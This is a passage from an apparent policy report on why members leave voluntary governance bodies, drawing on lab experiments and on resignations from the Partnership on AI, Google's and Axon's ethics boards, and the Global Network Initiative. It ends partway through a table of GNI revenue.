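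Easy exit can also do harm when members cannot see clearly what their partners are doing. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) had pairs work on joint projects whose results depended partly on chance, and partners had only imperfect information about each other's effort. Pairs did better overall when leaving was hard. When it was easy, too many people left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave and didn't want to be left alone in the project. An exit cascade could start this way without anyone having broken a promise. AI companies cannot observe most of each other's safety work, so their situation is probably closer to this experiment than to one in which everyone sees exact contributions. The finding is a small argument for the Forum's three-year funding commitment.

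### The threat of expulsion

A body can also discipline members by threatening to remove them. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested this with 128 Brown University undergraduates in groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every student received 10 experimental dollars, each worth 3.5 US cents, and decided how much to put into a group account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every member, including the contributor. Contributing a dollar therefore cost a student 80 cents but produced $3.20 for a full group. Students earned about US$25 in a session of roughly an hour and a half.

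In the expulsion version, students saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to remove people after every round except the last. If at least half the current members voted against someone, that student spent the remaining rounds in a second group, with only 5 experimental dollars a round and no votes. Everyone who had voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, or about one real cent.

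Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the students' money in the first round to 8% in the last. When the same students then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached almost 98% by round 12. Other students played the expulsion version twice, and in the second game every remaining member contributed all their money in rounds 10 to 13. Average earnings rose even when Cinyabuguma and colleagues included the expelled students.

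The groups expelled few people. The average was 4.5 among students who had first played without expulsion, and 2.25 and then 1.25 among those who played the expulsion version twice. A few votes against someone usually worked as a warning, and most low contributors responded by giving more. Surprisingly, students who contributed more tended to cast fewer votes against low contributors. If AI bodies work the same way, the most safety-minded members may not be the ones who push to expel a bad member.

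Expulsion improved discipline, but the group also lost the expelled members' contributions. Most of them had been giving something, on average just over 6 experimental dollars in the round before they were expelled. If they had stayed and kept contributing that much, every other member would have received another $1.20 a round. An AI body that removed a large developer would face a much bigger version of this problem.

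In the final round, when players could no longer vote to expel anyone, contributions dropped sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues concluded that fear of expulsion had been the main reason people contributed and that it had kept trust from developing. Still, the students who played a second game with expulsion quickly returned to high contributions. An AI company that complies only because it fears removal might likewise stop complying once it has decided to leave.

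The threat of expulsion was strong partly because expelled students lost most of their earnings. In a full group where everyone contributed everything, each member earned 32 experimental dollars a round. An expelled student earned about 5, because most people in the second group soon stopped contributing. By contrast, a frontier developer expelled from a voluntary body would keep its models, staff and customers. The students also knew exactly what everyone had contributed and needed only half the votes to expel someone, a lower threshold than the Global Network Initiative's.

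Firms may also be less willing to punish than students playing for small sums. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that players who cared only about their own earnings, and knew the others did too, would have no reason to vote to expel anyone. The threat of expulsion worked because some players were annoyed enough by free-riding to pay to punish it, or because others believed they were. Company directors get annoyed too, but they have to justify a vote to colleagues and shareholders, and they may worry about a lawsuit or losing a business partner.

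A body that expels a member must also decide whether to take it back. In a later experiment by the economists Alice Solda and Marie Claire Villeval, exclusion improved cooperation when the excluded person returned quickly and when the group chose the length of the exclusion. A quick return also limited retaliation. These results cast some doubt on the Global Network Initiative's fixed two-year wait after a termination, although two years may be reasonable for a company that has to rebuild its human-rights procedures.

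### How voters judge a withdrawal

A protest resignation is largely aimed at an audience, which laboratory games leave out. The best experimental evidence on how the public judges an exit concerns governments. In *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) ran four survey experiments in the United States in 2018 and 2020. Before two of the experiments, they asked respondents whether the country should leave or remain in international organisations that sometimes fall short. About 65% preferred to remain.

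In those two experiments, 1,824 attentive respondents chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. The candidates' policies and personal characteristics varied randomly and independently, so the effect of advocating withdrawal can be separated from that of, say, a candidate's experience. Republicans were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate who advocated withdrawal, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely. The average effect across all respondents was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero.

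The remaining experiments varied the reason for leaving. In 2018, respondents read about an economic organisation in which American efforts to improve the country's trade position had not succeeded. Some also read one sentence saying that analysts thought the organisation harmed national security, worsened the effects of globalisation or cost too much. Support for withdrawal was 12% without such a sentence and 25% with one. This suggests that the reasons given in a resignation letter could matter a lot to people who know little else about the dispute.

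Which reason is given may not matter much, though. In the 2020 version, a candidate boasted of having left three organisations, including NATO. Adding that the organisations did not advance American interests raised approval of the policy by 0.14 points on a four-point scale. Adding that their headquarters needed to move, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had intended as an irrelevant reason, raised it by 0.10 points, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The national-interest reason did clearly better on only one of four questions, which asked how much the candidate had achieved for the respondent personally.

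Prior loyalties mattered more than any of these sentences. In the 2018 experiment, 42% of Republicans but only 4% of Democrats wanted to withdraw. In 2020, the national-interest reason changed independents' views but had no clear effect on supporters of either party. People who already distrust AI companies or campaign groups would probably judge a resignation from an AI body in line with that distrust.

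These experiments measured approval of the exit, but an AI body would care more about what people then thought of the body. The Good Authority article *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports evidence from the United States and Argentina that signals of withdrawal weakened public support for the Paris Agreement on climate change, especially among the withdrawing leader's supporters. An exit can therefore weaken public support for an agreement, but the loss may come mostly from people who already trusted whoever is leaving.

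### When civil society loses its seat

A multistakeholder body often cites its civil society members as a reason to trust it. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, tested whether including such members improves the public's view of international climate talks. They recruited an international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. When participants could choose a five-person national delegation, most split it fairly evenly between government officials and representatives of other organisations.

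In *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, Gampfer (2013) reported another experiment. Some participants saw a delegation made up only of government officials, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated how transparent, representative and effective the talks would be, and the ratings barely differed between the two groups.

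The results were different when participants learned that the delegation's makeup would change. Those who had seen the mixed delegation were told to imagine that only officials would attend from the following year, and their ratings fell sharply on all three measures. Ratings rose substantially among those who first saw an officials-only delegation and then learned that the other organisations would join.

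A body may therefore gain little public credit from having civil society members but lose a lot when they leave. If so, the Frontier Model Forum, which never had any, is at less risk of this loss than the Partnership on AI. The finding also gives companies founding a new body a reason to leave campaign groups out from the start. But the large effects may be exaggerated, because participants answered the same questions before and after a single change was pointed out to them and could easily guess that it was supposed to matter.

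The governments in this scenario also excluded all the organisations at once, whereas a campaign group that walks out of an AI body chooses to go and usually goes alone. Some people would treat its departure as an expert's warning and others as a refusal to compromise, probably depending on how credible they find the group. *Legitimacy Politics* (Cambridge University Press, 2023) drew on survey experiments in several countries and found that statements by civil society representatives, among others, affect whether citizens consider international organisations legitimate. It also found that speakers have more influence when people find them credible.

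Criticism from a group that remains a member differs from a resignation. A direct test would describe the same AI body to all respondents, tell some that a member had criticised it and others that the member had resigned, and vary whether that member was a company or a campaign group. Most people would never hear of a real resignation, so its effect on general public opinion would probably be far smaller than in a survey, where researchers tell respondents about it. Regulators, journalists and the body's other members are more likely to notice, but these experiments did not sample them.

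## Resignations from the Partnership on AI and from company AI ethics boards

When a member resigns, outsiders cannot observe what the body would have done had the member stayed. At best, they can compare what the member wanted when it joined with its reasons for leaving, and then watch what the body does next. Access Now's departure from the Partnership on AI suits this approach unusually well because Access Now explained why it joined and why it left.

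### What Access Now wanted

Access Now expected more from the Partnership than the Partnership was set up to give. When Access Now announced that it was joining, it said it hoped to help develop evidence-based policies and to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for human rights harms. It saw ethical principles as only a first step and wanted binding safeguards as well. Fanny Hidvegi, one of its staff, already sat on the expert group behind the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, and Access Now saw the Partnership as a way to continue that work on a larger scale.

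The Partnership relies on persuasion, so some disappointment was predictable. Access Now resigned about a year later, on 13 October 2020 according to a chronology by CAIDP, a research group on AI policy. Access Now complained in its letter to the Partnership's leaders that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. The partners also disagreed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

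The complaint about civil society's role is the hardest to check, because groups can lose influence without losing their seats. The Partnership listed 50 non-profits in January 2020 and 52 in February 2021, even after it moved two broadcasters into a separate media category. But as VentureBeat (2020) pointed out in its report on the resignation, the Partnership published its members' names but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders couldn't tell whose arguments had prevailed.

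Access Now was better able to judge whether companies consulted it than what had changed inside them. Its complaint about bans mostly concerned a poor fit with the Partnership. It acknowledged that the Partnership's work could not be reconciled with its own positions, and it wanted to focus on places where governments were already considering bans.

The Partnership could oppose a technology when it chose to. In April 2020 it published a paper on why US officials should not use PATTERN, an algorithm that predicts whether federal prisoners will be arrested again, to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. But PATTERN was a government tool, while facial recognition was sold by two of the Partnership's own members, Amazon and Microsoft, which were among its best-known vendors. This may well have affected the Partnership's willingness to oppose facial recognition.

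Access Now's resignation letter set no conditions for staying or returning. The organization may have made demands in private, but in public it announced its decision and thanked the Partnership for "a good learning experience". The only specific concession the Partnership could have offered was therefore a ban that Access Now had already given up on getting.

### How the Partnership responded

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, asked for patience, telling VentureBeat that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry's practices takes a long time. Lyons said some companies had already made incremental changes because of their membership, and gave the example of Facebook, Microsoft and others taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI). Lyons also mentioned work on fairness and transparency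 but declined to identify the companies involved.

This is weak evidence against Access Now's complaint. Entering a contest doesn't require a company to give up a product or consult anyone, and nobody outside the Partnership could check the unnamed examples. On facial recognition, Lyons said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact and would not always be in the best position to take a stance. The Partnership had produced an educational resource on the technology that year without recommending for or against its use.

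Amazon and Microsoft both temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to US police during the protests of June 2020, four months before Access Now resigned. Public pressure had achieved part of what Access Now could not get from inside the Partnership. For a campaign group with limited staff, that was a fairly good reason to leave, even if the Partnership was doing useful work on other subjects.

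The Partnership changed in the following year, though Access Now's resignation was probably not the cause. In December 2020 the Partnership announced that Lyons was leaving. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, took over and began renewing the strategic plan in consultation with partners. According to its *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), the Partnership then revised its process to give partners more ways to take part and to define its relationship with them more clearly. In November 2021 it appointed its first head of inclusive research and design, whose job included seeking out people excluded from earlier discussions.

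These reforms bear some relation to the complaint about civil society's shrinking role. But new chief executives often start with a strategy review, and the Partnership did not publicly connect any of the changes to the resignation. The reforms also did not address the ban, and neither of the Partnership's next two annual reports includes a position on facial recognition. The one specific demand on record before the exit was therefore still unmet more than a year later, and there is little sign that the resignation disciplined the Partnership.

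### Baidu's reasons

Baidu had left four months before Access Now, with much less criticism of the Partnership. Baidu had joined in 2018 as the first Chinese member. At the time, the Partnership called this the beginning of its entrance into China and promised to add more Chinese members. Lyons argued that a discussion of AI's future without China would be incomplete.

In June 2020 Baidu said it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal of its membership. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government website, Lyons attributed the departure to Baidu's weaker financial outlook and said the company hoped to return in 2021. The same article cited as background US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, the dispute over the telecom company Huawei and American criticism of China's response to COVID-19.

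Many observers found Baidu's stated financial reason for leaving unconvincing. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited *Wired*'s estimate that membership cost companies a few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so a fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of it. In *Import AI 202*, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, also found a financial motive puzzling, since the dues were small and Baidu had made a profit. OpenAI was itself a partner, so Clark probably had some idea of what membership cost.

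Comparing the fee with total revenue is a bit misleading, however, because a policy or research department pays for a membership out of its own budget. Many departments had to find savings in the first months of the pandemic, and an overseas discussion group would be easy to cut.

The Partnership on AI's own records make the financial explanation more plausible than the press coverage did. The *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists 23 companies as partners in January 2020. Seven of them were missing from the next list, in February 2021: Baidu, Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. Larger companies had bought two of these, the start-ups Cogitai and Element AI. Excluding those two and Baidu, four of the remaining 20 companies left within about a year. None of the four was Chinese, so tension between the United States and China can't explain departures such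 as PayPal's.

Baidu did not rejoin in 2021 and was not on the March 2026 partner list. None of the other six companies was back on the list by then either, so companies that leave the Partnership seem rarely to return, whatever made them leave. Baidu's absence is therefore weak evidence that money was a pretext, even though Baidu could surely have paid the fee in one of those years.

Baidu's other memberships don't establish whether it left the Partnership on AI for financial or political reasons. On 30 June 2020 it joined Open Invention Network, a US-based group whose members agree not to use certain patents against each other (Open Invention Network, 2020). This counts against the political explanation, since a company under orders to avoid American organisations would hardly have joined one. Joining is free, so the decision is also consistent with the financial explanation. A year later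 Baidu led 36 Chinese technology companies into an alliance to develop AI applications, according to Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021). Baidu was evidently still willing to join alliances, though one that develops products at home offers a more direct commercial return than a discussion of ethics abroad.

Both political tension and the membership fee may have contributed to Baidu's departure. Political tension reduces what a Chinese company can gain from belonging to an American-led body, so a fee that was worth paying in 2018 may not have been worth paying in 2020. The best test would have been an offer of free membership, because if Baidu had still stayed away, cost could not have been the main obstacle. There is no public record of such an offer.

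The Partnership only partly realized its hopes for China. By February 2021 it had added the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a research centre in Beijing, and in 2025 it added Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. No large Chinese technology company appears on the 2026 membership list. Politics may be keeping these companies away, but Baidu was the only one that joined even in calmer years.

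### Departures visible in the partner lists

Only the exits of Access Now and Baidu attracted attention, but comparing the partner lists shows many more. The table follows the 94 organisations named in January 2020 through the Partnership on AI's February 2021 report to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). It counts renamed organisations, such as Facebook, as having stayed, and keeps each organisation in its 2020 category.

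| Type of partner | On the list in January 2020 | Still there in February 2021 | Still there in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 16 | 10 |
| Non-profits | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| Academic institutions | 21 | 21 | 21 |

More than half the companies dropped out of the Partnership on AI's membership in six years, compared with 12% of the non-profits and none of the academic institutions. Anyone who knew only about the protest resignation would probably have guessed the opposite. The companies that left include Accenture, McKinsey, Samsung, SoftBank and the New York Times, and as far as the public record shows, they left quietly.

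The difference is probably due to money, because the Partnership asks companies for an annual contribution. A university centre that has lost interest can stay on the list for years without anyone having to approve a payment. Being on the list is therefore better evidence of continued commitment from a company than from a non-profit, though still weak evidence.

A company's absence from the partner list also does not always mean it has cut ties with the Partnership. Salesforce was off the list by February 2021 and is not on the 2026 one, yet in the 2025 report its chief ethical and humane use officer praises the company's collaboration on one of the Partnership's steering committees. Either Salesforce works with the Partnership without being a partner, or the list is incomplete. Similarly, the Partnership claimed more than 100 partners in January 2020 but named only 94 on its list.

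Some members left even earlier. eBay joined in May 2017, according to Associations Now's *Partnership on AI Welcomes New Members, Including 14 Nonprofits* (2017), and had left by January 2020. Human Rights Watch is also missing from the January 2020 list, but both VentureBeat and the DeepLearning.AI article still described it as a member later that year. If the list is right, reporters covering the Partnership had missed the departure of one of the world's best-known human-rights organisations.

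Amnesty International and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, disappeared from the Partnership on AI's list of partners between January 2020 and February 2021. The January report had quoted a UNI Global director who called the Partnership's meetings "invaluable spaces". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had earlier publicly resigned from the Global Network Initiative, was still a partner in February 2021 but not in March 2026.

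The dates don't establish that Access Now's exit led the other groups to leave. Amnesty and UNI Global may have left before Access Now did, and EFF stayed for at least four months after the letter. VentureBeat described Amnesty as a current member in October 2020, which would mean it left after Access Now, but the same article was apparently wrong about Human Rights Watch. All of these groups could also have reached the same conclusion about the Partnership separately.

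### Growth without some of the critics

Losing Access Now and Baidu seems to have done little harm to the Partnership's membership or finances. The Partnership had 98 partners in February 2021 and 95 a year later, but then grew to more than 140. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all stayed. A $300,000 fee from Baidu would have been under 4% of the $8.14 million in revenue it projected for 2019, and Access Now, as a non-profit, probably contributed little or nothing.

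The Partnership also kept recruiting non-profits. Four fact-checking and media organisations (Code for Africa, First Draft, Full Fact and Meedan) had joined by the time of the February 2021 list. The Partnership's *PAI Welcomes New Global Partners* later announced new partners including Data Privacy Brasil and TechEquity Collaborative. The think tank Demos and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network joined in September 2024, according to Omidyar Network's *Partnership on AI welcomes Demos, Ingka Group* (2024).

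The Partnership on AI recruited faster in 2026. Five organisations joined in April, including MLCommons, which works on measuring AI systems, and the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's economic benefits. The Partnership announced six more partners in September and another eight, focused on mental health and well-being, in October. If no partners left, the total would be about 160.

This kind of growth is equally consistent with a less favorable explanation, that the Partnership could ignore critics because it could replace them. Looking at which non-profits left, rather than how many, helps in deciding between the two explanations.

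Six of the 50 non-profits on the 2020 list were no longer partners by 2026. Two, the British think tank Doteveryone and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had closed down. The other four were the rights groups Access Now, Amnesty and EFF, and the trade union federation UNI Global Union. When Access Now resigned, VentureBeat named the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty and EFF as other members that had led or supported bans on facial recognition. Of these four supporters of bans, only the ACLU was still a partner in 2026, compared with 43 of the other 46 non-profits.

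This is close to what Hirschman feared, that an organisation would keep most of its members but lose the ones most likely to object. But four groups are a tiny sample, and VentureBeat was giving examples of partners that wanted bans, not a full list. The Partnership still includes the AI Now Institute, a persistent critic of the technology industry, and Article 19, a free-expression group. It has therefore not removed all its critics, and nothing suggests that it tried to.

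The ACLU wanted much the same thing as Access Now but stayed in the Partnership, so Access Now's exit doesn't by itself show that the Partnership was useless to supporters of a ban. The ACLU may have valued the Partnership's other work more than Access Now did, or it may have stopped paying attention to a membership that required little of it.

On balance, the exits seem to have somewhat narrowed the range of opinion inside the Partnership without reducing its size or income. The newer non-profits may object as strongly as the departed members did when a paper concerns a partner's product, but an outsider would have trouble finding out because the Partnership seldom revealed who had argued for what.

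### Google's advisory council and Axon's ethics board

Some companies have set up their own AI ethics boards. The company picks the members, who serve as individuals and can only advise. These boards are weaker than multistakeholder bodies, but resignations from them are easier to interpret because they involve only one company and often only one disputed decision.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year and advise on how to apply the company's AI principles. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

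One of the council's eight members had left, but the petition almost certainly mattered more than that resignation. The employees wanted a different member on the council, but Google dissolved it and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google did not pause any product. In February 2025 it removed from its principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. A council that met four times a year and had no vote probably couldn't have prevented that, but it would have given outsiders a place to object.

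Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, founded an AI ethics board in 2018 and the following year accepted its recommendation not to put facial recognition on the cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it was developing such drones anyway. It proposed them as a defence against school shootings, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas.

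Within days, nine of the board's twelve members resigned and Axon paused the project. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one supporter apparently resigned too, presumably in protest at how the company had gone ahead. The nine wrote in a joint statement that, before the announcement, they had pleaded with Axon to pull back.

The Axon case is much better evidence of discipline than anything in the Access Now case. The board had put a specific demand on record before anyone resigned, and Axon then met it, at least temporarily. Axon could not easily replace three-quarters of its ethics board in a week, whereas the Partnership could do without one campaign group indefinitely. Axon knew that members were leaving when it declared the pause, but it might have retreated even without the resignations, because civil-liberties groups and many commentators had attacked the plan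 as soon as Axon announced it.

Axon also lost most of the people who had been willing to vote against it. It later set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council and again chose the members itself. Its pause did not commit it to abandoning the Taser drone. In 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a maker of small drones that police and soldiers fly indoors. The purchase expanded the business to which an armed drone would belong, though it did not put a Taser on a drone.

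The older promise on facial recognition has turned out less well. The board won it in 2019 through argument rather than resignations, and it held for about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list of roughly 7,000 names. Axon described this as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, a law professor among the nine who had resigned, criticised the company from outside the board for going ahead without enough public debate.

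## Three resignations from the Global Network Initiative

Three non-company members resigned from the Global Network Initiative between October 2013 and July 2016, for largely different reasons. Because they all left the same organization, their resignations are easier to compare than those from Google, Axon and the Partnership on AI, which differ greatly from one another. Unlike the two AI bodies, the Initiative also assesses its member companies, and all three resignations were at least partly about how far anyone could trust companies to keep their promises.

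### Two groups that left before the launch

The first groups to leave did so before the Initiative launched. Amnesty International had been in the talks since mid-2006, and in August 2008 it received the final principles and the rules for carrying them out. That October, Amnesty International (2008) announced that it would not endorse them or take part in the next phase. It had complained repeatedly that ambiguous wording would let companies get around their promises, and the negotiators had postponed several decisions about how to monitor the companies. Global Voices, a citizen-media network, reported at the launch that Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, had also left. Reporters Without Borders liked the Initiative's direction but thought the Initiative lacked the means to enforce its rules.

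These departures came before the Initiative existed, so they were not resignations, but the argument over enforcement is clearly older than the Initiative. Rebecca MacKinnon, a co-founder of Global Voices who took part in the talks, defended the result by arguing that the groups that had signed up, including Human Rights Watch and Human Rights in China, would not risk their reputations on something meaningless. By the same reasoning, outsiders should have thought somewhat less of the Initiative when Human Rights in China resigned eight years later.

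MacKinnon also wrote that the Initiative would have to prove its value in "the next couple of years" with a tough enough way of evaluating companies. The Initiative published its first assessments in January 2014, more than five years after its launch.

### How the assessments work

Member companies promise to respect users' freedom of expression and privacy when governments tell them to hand over data, remove content or restrict communications. An assessment examines whether a company has procedures for handling such demands and whether it follows them. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) sets out the current process:

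1. The company and its assessor agree on a set of case studies, typically eight. About half concern specific government demands. Non-company members can propose cases, and the assessor must list any that were not used and explain why.
2. Either the company or the assessor writes the first draft. If the company writes it, the assessor checks the answers and can ask for more evidence.
3. The company gets two chances to correct errors and take out confidential material.
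4. A task force of members questions the company and the assessor, then makes a preliminary decision. The board makes the final one.
5. The Initiative publishes the decision in its annual report, and the company publishes its own account within six months.

The company chooses and pays the assessor, but the board decides whether the company passes. It judges whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to implement the principles and is improving over time. To discourage assessors from being lenient, the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* bars them from taking a job with the company for twelve months after the assessment.

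Companies can withhold information to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or their competitive position. The assessor must say if this seriously hampered the work, but can include non-public information in the report only with the company's permission. The board therefore sees less than the assessor but more than the public. If an AI body copied this process, its members would probably cite competition much more often, since a frontier developer's training methods and unreleased models are among its most valuable secrets.

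### EFF and the secret orders

The digital-rights group EFF helped negotiate the Initiative's principles and was a member from the start. According to EFF's press release, its work as a member included coordinating opposition to a British communications surveillance bill and publishing a paper on how companies deactivate accounts. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about how the agency obtained data from internet companies and interfered with their security.

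In its resignation letter of 10 October, EFF (2013) pointed out that companies could not discuss the secret orders they received. It did not believe any audit, however independent, would uncover weaknesses a government had secretly introduced. EFF was therefore no longer willing to sign joint statements that relied on what companies said about their own products.

EFF said it would not feel comfortable taking part "until serious reforms of the US surveillance programs are in place". This meant EFF might return, but only the US government could meet its condition. At most, the Initiative could have offered to leave EFF's name off joint statements.

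EFF acknowledged that many in the industry also disliked the secrecy. It supported other groups' wish to remain, gave the Initiative much of the credit for making companies more aware of censorship and surveillance, and offered to keep working with it from outside.

The Initiative replied in a press statement, which appears in Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative*. It thanked EFF, mentioned that it had just admitted six new members and observers, and said it was calling on governments to be more open. It had indeed asked 21 governments, a month before EFF left, to report their surveillance requests and let companies disclose them. In December, the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Internet Company Principles on Global Government Surveillance Reform* (2013) backed a call by several member companies to end bulk data collection.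 The Initiative's push for openness began before EFF resigned, so the resignation can hardly explain it.

The first assessments came out three months after EFF left, and Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reported that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had all been found compliant. But the Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that the assessors had limited access to company information, partly because the companies had invoked attorney-client privilege. This made the clean results less reassuring, although EFF's own complaint was somewhat different and concerned secret orders.

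EFF's complaint has not been resolved. The present rules require assessors to report serious gaps in their access, so the board learns that information is missing but still doesn't receive it. The rules also allow for the possibility that the law forbids a company to disclose relevant information. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, but that programme was separate from PRISM and BULLRUN, the two EFF had named. On its page about the Initiative, EFF still says it left over those two programmes.

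Secret orders would have undermined the Initiative's audits equally whether it was run well or badly, so EFF's exit was good evidence about the limits of auditing but almost none about how well the Initiative was managed. EFF and Amnesty also later joined and left the Partnership on AI. The two groups seem fairly ready to leave voluntary bodies, whether or not those bodies audit their companies, so their departures are weaker evidence about any one body.

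### NYU and the telecom companies

The NYU centre's resignation is closer to what Hirschman had in mind, because the centre had tried for months to change the Initiative and failed. The centre's directors, Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz, had taken part in the Initiative's founding negotiations. Since spring 2015 they had argued that it lacked the money, staff and shared purpose to do its job, according to the centre's letter of 29 January, *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2016).

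The immediate dispute was about seven telecom companies. The Initiative had been working with the industry since announcing a two-year collaboration in 2013 (Global Network Initiative, 2013), and it now wanted these companies as members. The NYU centre also wanted them to join, but proposed admitting them as observers for 2016 and settling the Initiative's purpose, standards and funding before agreeing the terms of full membership. The board approved the membership terms in December 2015 anyway. On 1 February 2016, the Initiative announced that Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, TeliaSonera and Vodafone had become observers and aimed to be full members by March 2017 (Global Network Initiative, 2016).

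The centre feared that the companies would see little reason to accept reforms once they knew their terms of entry. This concern was sensible, since a body has the most leverage over a company before the company joins. But companies may refuse to join a body if they don't know what it will later demand of them. Other members evidently saw the deal differently. Arvind Ganesan of Human Rights Watch, who sat on the board, welcomed the telecom companies in the announcement.

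All seven, which had more than 1.5 billion customers between them, became full members in March 2017. Global Network Initiative (2017) confirmed that they had agreed to regular assessment, and they then went through it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* lists all seven among the eleven companies in the next cycle, after which the board made five recommendations to four companies. The centre's specific demand was therefore rejected, but its fear that the deal was premature was only partly justified.

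Some of the telecom companies have since dropped out of the assessments. Millicom and Telefónica are missing from the Initiative's list for the 2021/22 cycle, and Vodafone is missing from the current one. Full members must be assessed, so all three have probably left, although the lists include no reasons. BT, which joined later, is no longer listed either. If these were exits, they were much quieter than NYU's, and they removed companies that the rules were meant to govern.

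### From compliance to good faith

The centre's most serious complaint was about the standard for judging companies. In spring 2015, it said, the board had removed every reference to "compliance" from the Initiative's core documents to make membership more attractive to the telecom companies. The board would instead judge whether a company had committed to the principles and was making a good-faith effort to apply them. The centre called this "not a meaningful standard" because every member was already assumed to be making such an effort. If every company is expected to pass, outsiders can learn very little from the result.

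The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Publishes Updates to the Core Commitments of our Membership* (2017) confirms that the board approved revised principles in May 2015. It describes the changes mainly as aligning the principles with newer international standards on business and human rights, and does not mention the deletion.

The newer standard has a reasonable defence. Large companies receive thousands of government requests a year, and the Initiative argues that its board cannot determine whether they handled each one properly. A finding of full compliance would therefore go beyond what anyone had checked. The standard also requires improvement, and repeat assessments include a fairly concrete test of this, because the assessor must report whether the company acted on earlier recommendations. But a company that starts badly can improve for years and still fall short of the principles,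 so the centre was right that the newer standard is easier to meet.

The board still applies the good-faith standard. The Initiative again uses the word "compliance" in some descriptions of its work, including a fact sheet (Global Network Initiative, 2024), but the word is still absent from the question the board decides. This complaint has not been resolved, and the centre's resignation had no visible effect.

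The NYU centre also found the assessments too expensive for companies and too opaque for the public. Before it left, the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Strategic Review* (2015) had already combined two separate reviews into one and required each company to publish an account of its results. The centre's resignation therefore could not have caused these changes, and the centre evidently did not think they went far enough. EFF could have had some influence on them, because the strategic review began in 2014, after EFF's exit, and consulted former participants.

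More reforms followed much later. Until the current cycle, only the board reviewed the assessments. Now any member that meets the training, participation and confidentiality requirements can join the committee that does the first review. *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (Aung, 2025) traces this change to another strategic review in 2020–21 and to the growth in membership. *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (Aung, 2024) describes a further change that lets assessors rely on audits EU law already requires, which should save companies some work. Growth and European regulation explain these reforms much better than a resignation several years earlier does.

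Outsiders can also now read some findings about named companies. On corporate governance, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) reports that Zoom was advised to set up a human-rights function under a senior director, the Wikimedia Foundation to write down standard procedures for answering government demands, and MTN, an African telecom company, to simplify its human-rights handbook for regional staff. All three were being assessed for the first time. For Verizon, Google and Meta, the paper mentions only achievements in this area. Most case studies in the public reports are still anonymous, so the complaint about transparency has been met only in part.

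The assessments have become weaker in one respect. Under the 2015 reforms, companies were to be assessed every other year, but by 2017 the interval was "every two to three years". For companies scheduled for the second half of 2025, the review period began in October 2022, a year after the previous one ended. Case studies from the missing year are allowed only as exceptions. Longer gaps between assessments could be a sign that oversight is losing substance, but here they are probably due partly to growth, since the number of companies due for assessment has risen from three in the first cycle to fifteen in the current one.

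### The budget

The centre complained that the Initiative was trying to do all this on well under $1 million a year, and that the telecom companies were coming in as observers at a deep discount. It doubted that the Initiative could build a sound budget this way. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Global Network Initiative* show what happened to its revenue:

| Year | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2013 | $636,270 |
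| 2015 | $653,458 |
| 2016 | $845,254 |
| 2017 | $712,411 |
| 2018 | $827,761 |
| 2019 | $1,527,217 |
| 2022 | $1,630,492 |
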